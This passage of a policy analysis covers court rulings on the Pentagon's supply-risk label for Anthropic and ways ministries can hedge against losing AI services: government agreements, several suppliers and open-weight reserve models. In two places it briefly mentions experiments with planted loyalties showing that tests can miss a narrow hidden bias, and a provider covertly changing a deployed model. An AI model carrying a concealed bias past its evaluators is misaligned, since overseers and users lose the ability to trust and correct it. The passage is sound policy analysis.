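Anthropic's main technical argument was that it could not interfere with a model once the department had it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had offered no contrary evidence. A deployed copy of Claude does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read the department's prompts. Each new version replaces the old one completely, and the department and its cloud suppliers test it before anyone may use it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

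The court thought the government's conduct did not fit its claims. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude held the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified work. The day after the formal designation, a senior official wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

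The appeals court considered the next version of the model. It replied that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A customer who needs updates has to accept whatever the provider has trained into them, so a provider can influence a model without secret access. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

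Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, the law was meant to address deception and sabotage and did not cover a company that openly enforced limits the government disliked. She warned that any replacement supplier would also have to agree to the department's demands or risk the same label.

The appeals court said it did not disagree with the Californian ruling under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case.

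The ruling is not evidence that Anthropic tampered with anything, and it doesn't bind foreign governments. But a ministry that uses an ordinary API has stronger grounds for the Pentagon's complaint than the Pentagon did. Anthropic's best defence was that the department held a fixed copy of the model, tested each new copy and kept its prompts private. The ministry has none of these protections, because the provider can change the service at any time and receives every request.

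The Californian court also noted that the government had not explained why testing before deployment would fail to reveal hidden biases. One possible explanation, suggested by the experiments with planted loyalties, is that tests can easily miss a narrow bias. But this applies to every provider, so it is no reason to single out Anthropic.

### Agreements between governments

A provider's home government can override the provider's promise, so a buying government may want a promise from the home government too. Woodward and Rogoyski put negotiated access guarantees first in their proposed strategy for countries without a frontier developer. Chatham House reports that in June, while the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were in force, the G7 countries discussed a scheme for "trusted partners".

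The exemption of 26 June shows one form such a guarantee could take. Commerce attached a list of organisations to its letter and exempted them from the licence requirement. An agreement could put allied ministries on such a list before any crisis. It could also provide for continued service for perhaps 90 days after an order, so that hospitals or tax offices would not lose a tool overnight. The home government could also protect the model's behaviour by promising not to order covert changes to the service its partner receives.

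Nobody outside the home government could readily verify that last promise. Governments also tend to reserve the right to act on national security, and even the UK's testers lost their early access for a time. An agreement may still help, because breaking it would harm diplomatic relations in a way that breaking a company's contract does not. It also gives officials someone to call outside office hours.

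### Several suppliers

A second provider protects a ministry only if the two are unlikely to fail together. Suppose each of two providers has a 5% chance per year of being forced by a government order to stop service. If the orders are unrelated, both will stop in the same year about once in 400 years on average. If both providers answer to the same government and every order covers both, this will happen once in 20 years on average.

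The events of June suggest that the risks of relying on different American providers are related. While Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners, at the US government's request. A ministry that had planned to replace one company's newest model with the other's could have been left without either. Using providers under different governments offers better protection, although the ministry may have to accept a weaker model.

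An older model from the same provider would have been the simplest replacement in June, since the directive did not cover Anthropic's other models. A ministry that had already tested its work on Claude Opus 4.8 could have switched to it the same evening. This fallback takes little preparation, but it fails if an order covers the whole company.

### Open models as a reserve

No provider or foreign government can withdraw weights that a ministry has downloaded to its own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as a hedge and consider them more capable, but also more politically exposed, than people commonly assume. Many of the strongest come from China, so a country that relies on them may end up depending on China instead. Future versions may also not be free to download.

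Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 illustrates what a government would gain and lose. In the British and American testers' simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. A ministry would have to test the model separately on the ministry's own work.

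It also needs the hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. That would nearly fill the memory of a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, leaving little room for the documents the model has to process. A ministry would probably need two such machines or a smaller model. Several governments could share the cost, in line with Woodward and Rogoyski's proposal for pooled regional capability.

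Contracts offer little help with an open model, whose weights can be downloaded. In August, PSC (2026), an association of American government contractors, objected that the duties in GSA's June draft would be unworkable for developers of such models. These developers may not know who uses their models. The ministry therefore has to do for itself much of what a provider would otherwise promise, including filters, security updates and the investigation of faults.

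An untested reserve model may fail when the ministry needs it. The ministry should run its own scenarios on the model in advance, record the hash of the weights, and adapt its instructions and software to both services. It could then send a small share of ordinary work to the reserve all year. With ten million requests a year, 1% would provide 100,000 real examples and keep staff used to the reserve. Once or twice a year, it could switch a whole office over for a day without warning.

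A model with fixed weights also becomes outdated, as the appeals court's remark about amber implies. The ministry would need to choose and test a new reserve model every year or so. For some tasks no open model may be good enough, and the ministry would then need enough trained staff to do the work by hand until the service returns.
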